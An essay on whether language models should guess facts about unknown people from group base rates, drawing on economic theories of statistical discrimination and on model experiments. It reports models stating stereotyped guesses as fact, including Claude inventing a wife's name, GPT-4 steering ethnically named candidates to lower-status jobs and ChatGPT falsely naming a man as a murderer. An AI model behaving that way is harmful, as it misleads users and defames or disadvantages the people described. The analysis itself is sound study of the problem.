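# When a Language Model Knows Nothing About a Person: Should It Guess from Group Statistics?

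## What happens when a model is asked about someone it knows nothing about

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting one fragment of text after another. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about job applicants, new neighbours and themselves. Most of these people are long-tail persons, who appear rarely or never in the model's training text. The model can still produce an answer. A name alone suggests a country, a sex and a rough age, and each of these makes some facts about a person more likely. A group-based guess is an answer based on what is common among people who share a name, origin, sex, occupation or other feature. Economists have studied the human version since the early 1970s as statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently by group because group membership helps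 to estimate something unknown about them.

In a mild case, Gautam Mukunda (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had asked him to pass on its best wishes to his wife Suchitra. Mukunda is of Indian descent, but his wife's name is Eva Maria. He described the exchange in a Bloomberg Opinion column that ran elsewhere under several titles, including *AI Replicates Human Bias, Prejudice, and Stereotypes, Causing Harm in Multiple Industries*. The full text, which ThePrint ran in India as *When AI stereotypes, it doesn’t guess, it defaults* (2026), adds that he had never used the name Suchitra with Claude and knows nobody called that. His wife's real name was in the fourth line of the notes that Claude keeps about him between conversations. He guesses that the project he was working in, a separate workspace within the app, had no access to those notes. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, then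 Anthropic's most advanced public release.

When he asked where the name came from, Claude searched its memory, found no record of his wife's name and offered two explanations. Either it had pulled "a plausible-sounding South Asian name out of thin air", or it had confused context within a conversation. The first would be confabulation (or hallucination), a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Claude's explanations are weak evidence because they are also predicted text and, as it acknowledged, it had no record of why it wrote the name. The better evidence is that the name would suit the wife of an Indian man.

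### How a name becomes a guess

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It then picks one, usually from among the likeliest, and adds it to the text. This procedure doesn't require any facts about the person in question. If a sentence breaks off just before the name of someone's wife, the model still assigns probabilities to possible names, as it would for any other missing word.

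If the training text mentions a person often, the full name pulls strongly towards particular continuations. For a long-tail person that pull is missing, and what remains is whatever the parts of the name have tended to accompany in text about other people. In an ideal predictor the result would look like this:

P(fact | name) = Σ P(fact | group) × P(group | name)

The sum runs over the groups the person might belong to. P(fact | group) is a base rate, the share of a group that has a given property. The reference class is the group whose base rate someone applies to a person. A model doesn't have to compute this sum explicitly, but good predictions from a name alone would match its result.

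Suppose a surname makes it 90 per cent likely that a man belongs to a certain group, and that 60 per cent of the group come from one country, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. The chance that he comes from that country is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 54.5 per cent. If the model simply names that country, the reader can't tell that there is a 45.5 per cent chance the answer is wrong. A model can therefore have good internal probabilities and still be badly calibrated in what it tells people, meaning that the confidence it states doesn't match how often its answers are right.

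Guesses about very specific facts are less reliable. Even if Eva Maria had been of Indian descent, "Suchitra" would almost certainly have been wrong, because no first name belongs to more than a small share of Indian women. Everyone also belongs to many reference classes. Mukunda is a man of Indian descent and a columnist who writes in English for an American publisher, and the names common among the wives of men in one group differ from those in the other. A person's name makes the ethnic class more prominent than the others.

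Models can infer a lot about people from their names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave models the names and locations of people on US voter files and asked for their race or ethnicity. Accuracy reached 83.8 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent for a standard statistical method that combines name tables with data on where groups live. Removing the location hardly changed the models' accuracy. The approach also extended to religious sects in Lebanon and caste in India. Few ordinary voters have a biography online, so the models must be relying mostly on what they know about names rather than about the individuals. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) likewise attributes models' success at sorting names into 99 nationalities to knowledge from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns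 from general text.

A first name also carries information about sex and age. For an experiment on chatbots, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) took first names from North Carolina's voter rolls whose bearers were at least 90 per cent of one gender and ethnicity, and assigned each name the average age of the voters who had it. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the reverse inference by having six models choose which of two first names should fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the popularity of the name and race, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the sentence.

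### Experiments on invented people

Real training text is too messy to show when a model moves from general patterns to facts about individuals, so *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used an invented population. The standard run had 64,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. The researchers generated short biographies from sentence templates, 25 for each attribute, and trained a small model with 44 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on them. For each person, they kept back five of the 25 templates for testing, so that the model could not score well by repeating a sentence it had already seen.

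The researchers compared models against a no-knowledge baseline, the lowest average loss a predictor can reach if it has learned how common each attribute value is overall but knows nothing about individuals. This equals the entropy of the attribute's distribution, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of people with each value. For example, with 100 fields of study, a predictor at the baseline gives each field a probability of 1/100 and has a loss of log 100 per answer, whoever the question is about. A model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people.

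Training went through three phases. Very early, the models learned the overall spread of each attribute and reached the baseline. They stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, while the network formed the internal links that carry information from a name to the place where the answer goes. Only then did they begin to associate attributes with individuals. The phases came in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the model, the number of people and several training settings.

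The models began to confabulate about strangers when they began to learn about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues also tested them on 16,000 people who appeared in no training biography. The right response to a stranger in this world is the overall spread of values, which would score exactly at the baseline. Once the models started to learn about individuals, they scored worse than the baseline on strangers, and so worse than a model that had learned nothing about anybody, because they put high probability on particular wrong values. They were still less confident about strangers than about people in the training data.

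These models were not yet guessing by group, because the researchers drew names and attributes independently, so a surname carried no information about a birthplace. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and tied their surnames to attributes with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person received the value assigned to their surname, much as surnames in -kov often go with Russian birthplaces; otherwise, they received a random value from the whole list. The higher ρ was, the more often the models' answers about people absent from the training data followed the surname. The researchers then trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models did so less often when the tie was stronger, and going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

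Wang and colleagues call the tie between surname and attribute spurious and count answers that follow it as hallucinations, but they could have chosen otherwise. Under their procedure, a new person from the same population would have the attribute value tied to their surname with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, where K is the number of possible values. At ρ = 0.9, the surname-based answer would be right more than nine times in ten. The model's behaviour should therefore seem sensible to anyone who cares only about accuracy, but people who think an answer about a person should rest on something about that person will agree with the researchers. Much of the argument over group-based guesses starts from this disagreement.

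The group can also be an occupation, and the person need not be obscure. In one of their examples, a real model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery, which appears with the phrase "computer scientist" in far more Wikipedia articles (an overlap score of 0.0785, against 0.0099 for the academy). Adve has a Wikipedia page, and the fact was very likely in the model's training data. The model seems to have relied on which societies computer scientists generally join rather than on the fact about Adve, though a single example with matching overlap scores cannot prove the cause.

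### What a model can do when it has no facts

Suppose a user asks where a man whose surname ends in -kov comes from. The model can write that he is from Russia, which is a guess stated as fact. It can instead give a labelled estimate, which offers a probability and makes clear that it is based on group figures. For example, the model could say that it has no information about this man, but that surnames like his are common in Russia and Bulgaria, so either is more likely than, say, Portugal. Or it can abstain by saying that it does not know.

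Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *NameBERT* (2026) used 1,041 quiz questions whose correct answer is a person's name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined about 60 per cent of them. GPT-4o got 33.6 per cent right, and the mix of ethnic origins among the names it made up was close to the mix among the true answers. Newer models have long since overtaken both. The questions were about which person fits a description, not what is true of a given person, so the results show only that models vary in their willingness to guess.

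A model can also act on an assumption without stating it. It may draft a letter to the man in Russian, address him as "Mr", or rank his job application lower. The column in ThePrint cites a 2025 study by Xuechunzi Bai of the University of Chicago and colleagues, in which GPT-4 systematically recommended candidates with African, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Such a candidate never sees a false statement about himself, so he has nothing to correct. The only way to find the assumption is to compare many cases, for instance by changing the name and keeping everything else the same. If Claude had recommended an Indian restaurant for the couple's anniversary, its user might never have noticed anything odd.

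Silent assumptions are also the closest to what economists call statistical discrimination, because an employer who judges applicants by group averages usually doesn't say so. A guess stated as fact is a claim, and it becomes discrimination in this sense only if someone treats the person differently because of it.

### What the guess is about

How much a wrong guess matters depends on its subject. Getting a spouse's first name wrong, for example, is mostly harmless. *My Father, the Jazz Legend Who Never Was* (Crombie, 2026) describes a similarly benign case, in which a search engine's AI said that Crombie's father had recorded with Miles Davis and that Crombie himself had played 12 games for the football club Tottenham Hotspur. A confabulation like this need not be a guess from group statistics, since little about an insurance columnist in the United Kingdom suggests a father in the Duke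 Ellington band.

A correct guess about a sensitive trait, such as religion, ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, can do as much damage as a wrong one. Dasanaike infers caste and sect to study populations, where individual errors partly cancel out and nobody learns anything about a named person. Making the same inference about one person for a curious employer may expose something that person had chosen not to tell. In practice, sensitive guesses are hard to separate from harmless ones. "Suchitra" seemed a harmless default, but it included a guess about a woman's ethnicity.

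Accusations differ from other guesses for a statistical reason as well as a moral one. Serious crimes are rare in practically every group a name could suggest. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a fraud conviction, and three in 1,000 do in some occupation. The best guess about any member of that occupation is still that they have no conviction, and it will be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Base rates can therefore support a guess about a stranger's birthplace, but not an accusation of a crime, as when ChatGPT wrongly described the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen as the murderer of two of his own children. Labelling the claim as an estimate does not fully solve the problem. In the fraud example, a model could truthfully say that people in someone's occupation have three times the usual rate of fraud convictions, but this would leave the reader suspicious of a person who has almost certainly done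 nothing.

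## The case for guessing: the group average as the best available estimate

Most questions about strangers concern ordinary matters, such as where someone comes from or how much they earn, rather than accusations of fraud. People who defend group-based guesses start from the case where you have to act on an answer and know only the person's group. The group average will be wrong for nearly everyone, but on the whole no other number will be closer to the truth.

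The economist Edmund Phelps set out the reasoning in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), which begins with a traveller in a strange town who can eat at the hotel or elsewhere. If he always eats elsewhere without comparing them, he discriminates against the hotel and will sometimes miss a better dinner. This rule is still rational if finding out about restaurants costs enough and he believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. A profit-maximising employer is in the same position. If he believes that black applicants or women are less qualified on average, and learning about each applicant costs too much, he will use skin colour or sex as a "proxy for relevant data not sampled".

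This employer need not dislike anyone. The economist Gary Becker had earlier traced discrimination to racial tastes, such as a distaste for working alongside black colleagues, but Phelps was writing about employers without that distaste. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) reports that economists have put much effort into testing these classical theories in labour, housing and credit markets.

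### Deriving the estimate

In Phelps's model, the employer wants to know a quantity q, such as an applicant's skill, but sees only a test score y. The score is a signal, meaning information about the individual, and it contains some error:

y = q + u

Here u is random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to q. The notation comes from *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977), which reworked the model five years after the original. In this notation, α is the group's average skill, Var(q) is the spread of true skill within the group, and Var(u) is the spread of the noise.

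Suppose the employer gives the score a weight w and the group average the remaining weight, 1 − w. The estimate then misses the truth by w·u − (1 − w)(q − α), and its mean squared error is

w² Var(u) + (1 − w)² Var(q)

A high w lets in more of the test's noise. A low w throws away more of the real differences between people. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, which economists write as γ:

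γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

estimate = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × signal

γ is the reliability of the test and lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (no noise).

Suppose two groups have average skill of 100 and 90. In both groups, true skill and test noise each have a variance of 100, so γ is one half. If one applicant from each group scores 110, the best estimates of their skill are 105 for the first and 100 for the second. An employer who prefers the first applicant is reading the test correctly, because a score of 110 is more likely to include some good luck when it comes from the group with the lower average.

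As the test's noise grows without limit, γ approaches 0 and the estimates approach 100 and 90, whatever the two applicants scored. A language model given only a person's name is in the same position. It has no signal, so its estimate under Phelps's rule is the group mean.

Ignoring group membership makes the estimates less accurate. If the two groups are equally large, the best single estimate for everyone is 95, which is on average 5 too low for one group and 5 too high for the other. This adds 5², or 25, to the mean squared error, raising it from 100 to 125. If the employer still had the original test, ignoring the group would raise the error only from 50 to about 56. Group membership is most useful when nothing else is known about a person, so the case for guessing is strongest for long-tail people.

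The improvement is modest for any one person, though. The typical error falls from about 11.2 points to 10, which is still as large as the gap between the group averages. If skill follows a bell curve within each group, a random person from the lower-average group will be more skilled than a random person from the other group about 24 per cent of the time.

The rule also works for yes-or-no facts. If you write 1 for people born in a certain country and 0 for everyone else, the group mean is the base rate. When 60 per cent of a group were born in that country, the best estimate in Phelps's sense is 0.6. His argument therefore gives more direct support to answering "60 per cent" than to naming the country. To defend naming the country, you also have to argue that the user needs a single answer and that a wrong one does little harm.

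Phelps's traveller also has a reason to guess only because finding out takes a lot of effort, whereas a chatbot can often just ask. Claude could easily have asked Mukunda his wife's name, or sent its best wishes without naming her.

### When one group is harder to measure

Two groups can have the same average and still get different estimates. Phelps briefly mentions that this can happen when an employer regards white applicants' scores as more reliable than black applicants' scores. Aigner and Cain centred their analysis on this possibility. Most of Phelps's paper implies that scores are at least as informative for black applicants. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because research at the time suggested that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less well for black students.

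Suppose both groups have a mean of 100 and a true variance of 100, but the noise variance is 100 in the first group and 300 in the second. Then γ is one half in the first group and one quarter in the second. A person who scores 120 gets an estimate of 110 in the first group and 105 in the second, and a person who scores 80 gets 90 in the first and 95 in the second. The noisier test pulls estimates in the second group closer to the mean, which hurts people who scored above 100 and helps those who scored below it, while the average estimate in each group remains 100.

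The gains and losses no longer balance when an employer selects only the people with the highest estimates. Suppose an employer hires people whose estimated skill is above 110. Assuming bell curves again, about 16 per cent of each group is that skilled, but the estimate exceeds 110 for about 8 per cent of the first group and only about 2 per cent of the second. Aigner and Cain give an extreme version in which the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for black workers, and employers hire only workers they expect to be above average. Half the white workers and none of the black workers get jobs, although the two groups are equally skilled and no employer prefers either.

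Aigner and Cain also considered that employers who dislike risk would pay less for a worker whose skill they were less sure about, even if their best estimate of it was the same as for other workers. They doubted that this could explain much of the pay gap between black and white workers with the same schooling, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30 per cent. Large firms can withstand a few bad hires, and a large pay penalty for uncertainty would give somebody a reason to develop better tests.

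For a language model, the groups that are hard to measure are presumably those with little coverage in its training text. Suppose a user asks a model to compare two engineers who have each won a national prize, one in the United States and one in Laos. If the model has little information about what the Laotian prize is worth, under Phelps's rule it should treat the Laotian winner as closer to an average engineer. That winner then loses out because of a gap in the model's knowledge, which better information about the prize would fix. Checking the model's beliefs about Laotian engineers in general wouldn't reveal the problem, because those beliefs could be accurate.

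### Is it discrimination if each group gets its average?

Aigner and Cain mostly do not consider it economic discrimination when employers use group averages to set pay. They define economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, and they say a group suffers from it when its average wage is out of proportion to its average productivity. In Phelps's model, employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, so each group as a whole is paid what it produces. If the groups' average productivity really does differ, paying the same wage for the same test score would underpay the more productive group.

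They compare this with an employer who pays all college graduates one wage and all high-school graduates a lower one. Many individuals are paid more or less than they deserve, but this happens whenever employers have imperfect information, and neither group as a whole is paid less than its productivity warrants. They also object to defining statistical discrimination as judging people by their group rather than by their own characteristics, and ask whether a test score is one of a person's own characteristics or just puts them in the group of people with that score.

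Their own algebra gives the other side its best argument, however. If you average the estimate over everyone in a group who has the same true skill q, the noise cancels out and you get

average estimate = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × q

In the first example, people whose true skill is 100 get an average estimate of 100 if they are in the first group and 95 if they are in the second. Aigner and Cain call this unequal treatment of equally skilled people "profoundly disturbing", though they don't count it as economic discrimination by the employer. They take some comfort in employers learning about their workers over time, which pushes γ towards 1. This doesn't apply to a model that has no information about a stranger. Its γ is 0, so everyone in the second group gets an estimate of 90, however skilled they are.

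Without a signal about each person, no pair of estimates can both be right on average for each group and treat equally skilled people equally. Estimates of 100 and 90 meet the first standard, and an estimate of 95 for everybody meets the second. I don't think the word "discrimination" settles which standard matters more, and Phelps didn't treat his theory as an excuse. "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," he wrote, and he thought it was no less important for social policy to counter it.

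The defence also requires the averages to be right. Aigner and Cain rely on competition to correct errors, because an employer who overrates one group will overpay its members and lose out to rivals. They concede in a footnote that competition won't help if all employers make the same mistake. That exception is worrying for chatbots, because a few models trained on much the same text serve a great many people and may share a false picture of some group. How closely models' guesses match real base rates has to be measured. Even a correct average may partly result from earlier discrimination, including employers' self-fulfilling beliefs.

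### Schauer's defence of generalisation

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer takes the argument well beyond hiring, holding that general rules often lead to better outcomes than case-by-case judgement. Herrington (2004), in *Can Stereotyping, and Profiling, Ever Be Good Things?*, puts Schauer firmly on the side of Edmund Burke, who defended stereotypes as the wisdom of the ages, rather than William Blake, who said that to generalise is to be an idiot.

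Schauer's most familiar example in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* is car insurance. When he buys a sports car, his insurer assumes he has the risky driving habits of most sports-car owners. He says he doesn't, and that he could prove it if the company let him. Most people still accept this way of setting premiums as a fact of life.

Schauer makes a similar case about dogs. Many American towns banned pit bulls in the 1980s after a series of attacks, and some owners complained of canine racism. Harvard Gazette (2003) reports Schauer's reply that certain breeds are more likely to attack, so public safety laws can reasonably single them out. The magazine cites a Humane Society report that pit bulls accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987, though they made up only 1 per cent of American dogs. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as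 likely to kill someone as another dog. A ban can make sense even though almost no pit bull killed anyone, because a death is much worse than having to choose another breed.

Schauer argues that nobody can really judge each case on its merits, which is what people who object to generalisations usually want. Those who try just bring in generalisations of their own, so we might as well look for the best stereotypes we can find. This is how David Runciman sums up the argument in a London Review of Books review, quoted by the bookseller World of Books. It applies rather well to language models. A model that avoids guessing from a foreign-sounding name still has to write something, and if it assumes that the person speaks English and celebrates Thanksgiving, it has also guessed from a group, though a less conspicuous one.

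Schauer himself states several limits to the argument. A generalisation needs good data, and he says that no solid evidence supports, for example, the belief that gay men lack physical courage. He describes the New Jersey police practice of stopping African-American drivers as harassment, because it came from racial animus and poor training rather than from analysis of what predicts drug smuggling. He also warns that people overuse race and ethnicity because these are so easy to see. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, flight attendants had much more statistical reason to fear a paroled explosives expert from a militia who had paid cash for a one-way ticket, but nobody can spot such a person by looking. A model that has only a name to go on is especially prone to overusing race and ethnicity.

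In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Hinsch accepts that statistical profiling isn't wrong in itself but thinks that even accurate profiles can be unacceptably unfair. He suggests that computational profiling may be fairer than human judgement because it doesn't rely on human stereotypes or limited data. This is more plausible for a system trained on records of actual outcomes than for a language model, which learns from what people have written, including their stereotypes.

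In *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it*, a review of Schauer's book, Sugden points out that Schauer endorses statistical evidence in civil cases but doesn't extend the argument to criminal ones, where it seems to apply equally well. If group figures are enough to make someone pay damages, a defender of guessing needs to explain why they aren't enough to convict. The higher standard of proof in criminal cases doesn't explain it, because some statistics are lopsided enough to meet that standard.

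### One person, several base rates

People belong to many groups, as Mukunda does, and it often isn't obvious which group's base rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and everything so far has avoided it by assuming that each person has only one group and one average.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Ten of those present were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid. Three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was there, and he is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if you treat him as an attendee, 33 per cent if you treat him as a Canadian and 10 per cent if you treat him as a scout. (Taken literally, the figures give the answer away. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only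 10 people paid, so Alfred, the only person in both groups, must be one of them. Real statistics are seldom so helpful.)

One traditional rule is to use the narrowest group for which you have reliable figures. By this rule, former scouts at the rodeo are a better class for Alfred than attendees in general, because they are a subset of the attendees. But the rule can't decide between the scouts and the Canadians, because neither group contains the other, and Alfred is the only person in both. If you keep adding details, you eventually reach a class of one person, for which you have no statistics.

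Choosing the wrong group can be insulting as well as inaccurate. Roth and Tolbert retell a story about the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so her guess might have been reasonable based on race alone. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't. A defender of Phelps can correctly say that the woman broke the rule by ignoring an excellent signal. It is harder to excuse her for using a group average, because she could have used a much better group, people at the club who weren't in uniform.

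A language model may not have a single best guess about a person, because the guess depends on which group it uses. A surname, an occupation and a home town may each suggest a different answer about someone's religion, and its training data may include too few people who share all three to give a reliable estimate. The user won't know which group the answer came from.

Defenders of guessing can fairly reply that the problem isn't unique to people who like group statistics. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Anyone who wants to put a number on what Alfred did has to decide which facts about him to use.

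Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further by denying that there is a real problem. He thinks every probability depends on a method of prediction, so there is no true figure for Alfred. He considers a method useful if it is calibrated on the cases you care about, meaning that its predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. If the rodeo's owner wants to know how much money he lost, assigning 99 per cent to everyone present gives the correct total of 990 gatecrashers. But for the number of scouts who sneaked in, the same method predicts 9.9 when the answer is 1, so the owner needs another method.

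This reply works only if you care about totals. The owner can use calibrated estimates to work out how many people didn't pay, but not who they were, and that matters very much to Alfred.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that if two models disagree substantially about many people, at least one of them can be improved. Suppose one model gives each of 10,000 people a 70 per cent chance of some outcome and the other gives each a 30 per cent chance. You check a sample of these people and find that the true share is 40 per cent. The first model is 30 points too high, so you lower its predictions for this group by 30 points, which reduces its squared error. Then you look for another large group on which the models disagree, and repeat. Because every correction improves a model significantly, the process must end soon, with two models that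 nearly agree about nearly everyone.

I think this is the best answer to the reference class problem, at least for insurers, hospitals and anyone else who makes many predictions and later finds out what happened. It only partly applies to chatbots. A company whose model answers questions about millions of strangers makes enough predictions, but it rarely learns whether they were correct, and the procedure can't start without that information. Roth and colleagues also promise only that predictions will agree, not that they will be true. If it rains on a random half of all days, two forecasters who both say 50 per cent every day agree, but neither can tell you whether it will rain tomorrow.

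The models will still disagree about some people. The paper imagines one of them, Kasey, who gains nothing from hearing that the models agree about 99 per cent of the population. Its answer is that such people are few enough for an institution to have experts review their cases, or to use whichever prediction is most favourable to them. Höltgen has a similar reservation about rare and grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, where he thinks we can't expect a handful of predictions to be calibrated.

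## The case against guessing from its effects: beliefs that create group differences

Beliefs about a group can change the group's average. If employers expect little of a group, its members have less reason to acquire skills, and the expectation may come true. The guess is then correct, so checking it against the facts won't reveal the problem. The defence of guessing assumes that beliefs don't affect the average, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather.

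### Arrow's self-confirming beliefs

Kenneth Arrow described this possibility in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), a year after Phelps's paper. Phelps assumes that groups already differ in average skill, or in how well a test measures it, and that employers respond to the difference. In Arrow's account, employers can create the difference, because workers decide whether to become more productive based on how they expect employers to treat them. Two groups with the same abilities can end up with different skills just because employers expected them to.

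Borjas and Goldberg, in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, trace Arrow's result to two conditions. Finding out whether a worker is qualified costs money, and employers start with different expectations of different races or sexes. Equally productive workers may then earn different wages. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, keep the mechanism but assume equal pay within each job, since unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect. In their model, employers discriminate when they decide who gets the better job.

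### Two beliefs that both come true

Coate and Loury's simplest example uses a test with three results. Only qualified workers can pass and only unqualified workers can fail, but either kind may get an unclear result. Suppose the test is unclear for 60 per cent of qualified workers and 30 per cent of unqualified ones. Workers become qualified by training, at a cost that varies evenly across workers from 0 to 1. The better job is worth 1 to anyone who gets it. An employer loses twice as much by hiring an unqualified worker for it as it gains by hiring a qualified one.

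Employers hire everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails. They should hire a worker with an unclear result only if the chance that this worker is qualified is above two thirds, because of the higher cost of mistakes. If they believe that a share π of the group is qualified, Bayes' rule gives that chance as

0.6π / (0.6π + 0.3(1 − π)) = 2π / (1 + π)

This is above two thirds whenever π is above one half. So employers give a group the benefit of the doubt if they think most of its members are qualified, and otherwise they don't.

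| | Employers believe 70% are qualified | Employers believe 40% are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is qualified | 82% | 57% |
| Decision on unclear results | Hire | Reject |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job without training | 30% | 0% |
| What training is worth | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group that trains | 70% | 40% |

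Workers train if training costs less than it is worth to them. Because costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 70 per cent of workers train when training is worth 0.7 to them, and 40 per cent train when it is worth 0.4. Both beliefs are exactly right, though the groups may have started out identical.

If employers believe that more than half of a group is qualified, 70 per cent of the group will train, compared with 40 per cent if they believe that less than half is. So if employers start out believing that 51 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of another are qualified, the shares who train will end up 30 percentage points apart.

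A trained worker from the first group is certain to get the job, while an equally trained worker from the second has a 40 per cent chance. Employers also lose, because they gain less from the second group. From every 100 workers in the first group, they make 70 right hires and 9 wrong ones, a net gain equal to 52 right hires. They make only 16 hires from every 100 in the second, all of them right.

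A single employer who noticed this and started hiring second-group workers with unclear results would lose money on them, because 43 per cent really are unqualified. The new policy also wouldn't encourage more people to train, because workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury point out that this holds even if every employer understands the problem. To solve it, employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene.

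This is a problem for the argument that accuracy justifies guessing. A model that put the second group's chance of being qualified at 40 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, and employers who acted on its estimate would help keep it there. Coate and Loury write that group identity "conveys information only because employers expect it to". It would be a mistake to treat the figure as evidence of what the group is capable of.

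Employers may also create differences in how well they can judge people. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) combines Arrow's theory with Phelps's by letting an employer choose what to find out. Because attention is limited, the employer focuses on the group whose members are likely to have invested in their skills, which gives that group more reason to invest and the other group less. The employer therefore helps cause the difference Aigner and Cain describe, in which one group's test is noisier.

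### Does ignoring the group fix it?

The simplest remedy would be to make employers treat people with the same test result alike. Both groups would then have the same reason to train, which would remove the difference between them, but it could do so by making the first group train less rather than the second group train more. In the example, employers under this rule would hire people with unclear results as long as the second group made up less than two thirds of all workers. If it made up more, they would reject everyone with an unclear result, and the share of the first group that trains would also fall to 40 per cent.

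Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator usually can't see everything the employer saw. This objection is weaker for an automated screener, because a regulator with access to the model can resubmit the same application under another name, which isn't possible with a manager who remembers the first one.

They concentrate instead on a rule that employers must give the better job to both groups at the same rate. The rule sometimes works, but in this example it can make things worse. If the second group is less than about 19 per cent of the workforce, employers lose least by keeping their policy for the first group and hiring some second-group workers who failed the test. Second-group workers then have less reason to train, because they may get the job anyway. The share of them who train falls from 40 per cent to 35, then 32, and eventually settles at 30. Employers now hire 79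 per cent of each group, but they correctly believe that fewer second-group workers are trained than before.

### When the belief is simply wrong

Real employers may also be mistaken about a group. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) use the title phrase for discrimination that comes from incorrect beliefs about groups rather than from dislike or correct beliefs. They reviewed studies of discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that only 6.7 per cent allowed for inaccurate beliefs.

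Such beliefs can come from stereotypes or from missing information. An employer may be right about two groups in the whole population but not realise that mainly the more able members of one group apply. Experience often can't correct the error, and it corrects overestimates of a group more readily than underestimates. Suppose 70 per cent of a group are qualified, there is no test, and a wrong hire again loses twice what a right one gains. Hiring a random member of the group gains 0.1 on average. An employer who believes that only 40 per cent are qualified expects to lose 0.8, so he hires nobody and never learns that he is wrong. If he had made the opposite mistake, he would soon have learned of it from the bad hires.

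Bohren and colleagues also ran a hiring experiment. Some participants answered a set of questions as workers. Others, acting as employers, saw 20 worker profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave country (the United States or India), sex, age and details such as favourite drinks and films, but no test results. Employers offered less to Americans than to Indians and less to women than to men.

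Americans and Indians had done equally well, so a researcher who assumed that employers had accurate beliefs would conclude that they disliked Americans. Women had done worse than men by more than the wage gap suggested, so the same researcher would conclude that employers were also prejudiced against men. But when Bohren and colleagues asked employers what they expected, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse than Indians and that women would do only slightly worse than men. Mistaken beliefs explained most of the apparent preference for Indians. After the researchers told employers the true averages, the employers' offers to ten more workers moved in the direction those averages implied.

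This result gives some support to defenders of guessing, but whether more accurate guesses would help a group depends on what employers already believe about it. Correct averages help a group that employers have underrated, as these employers had underrated the Americans, and a model with the right base rates might help such a group too. But correct averages hurt a group that employers have overrated. These employers had underestimated how far the women fell behind the men, so correcting that mistake would widen the wage gap between the sexes. In Coate and Loury's example, correct averages would change nothing because employers already have them.

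### Language models sorting invented groups

Language models can also form false beliefs about groups that appear nowhere in their training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring consultant in a fictional town with four groups of residents, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and one applicant from each group, chose an applicant, and learned at once whether the hire had succeeded. The 20 jobs fell into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

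The researchers measured how far each group ended up in its own kind of job:

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of a group's jobs, in bits

The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group is split evenly between two, and 2 if each group is in only one. Random hiring scores 0.25, because chance leaves 40 hires somewhat uneven. People who played the same game in an earlier study scored 0.84. The leading models from each family averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to people, at 0.89 with reasoning. All of these models are now old, but within each family the newer and larger ones sorted groups into classes more strongly.

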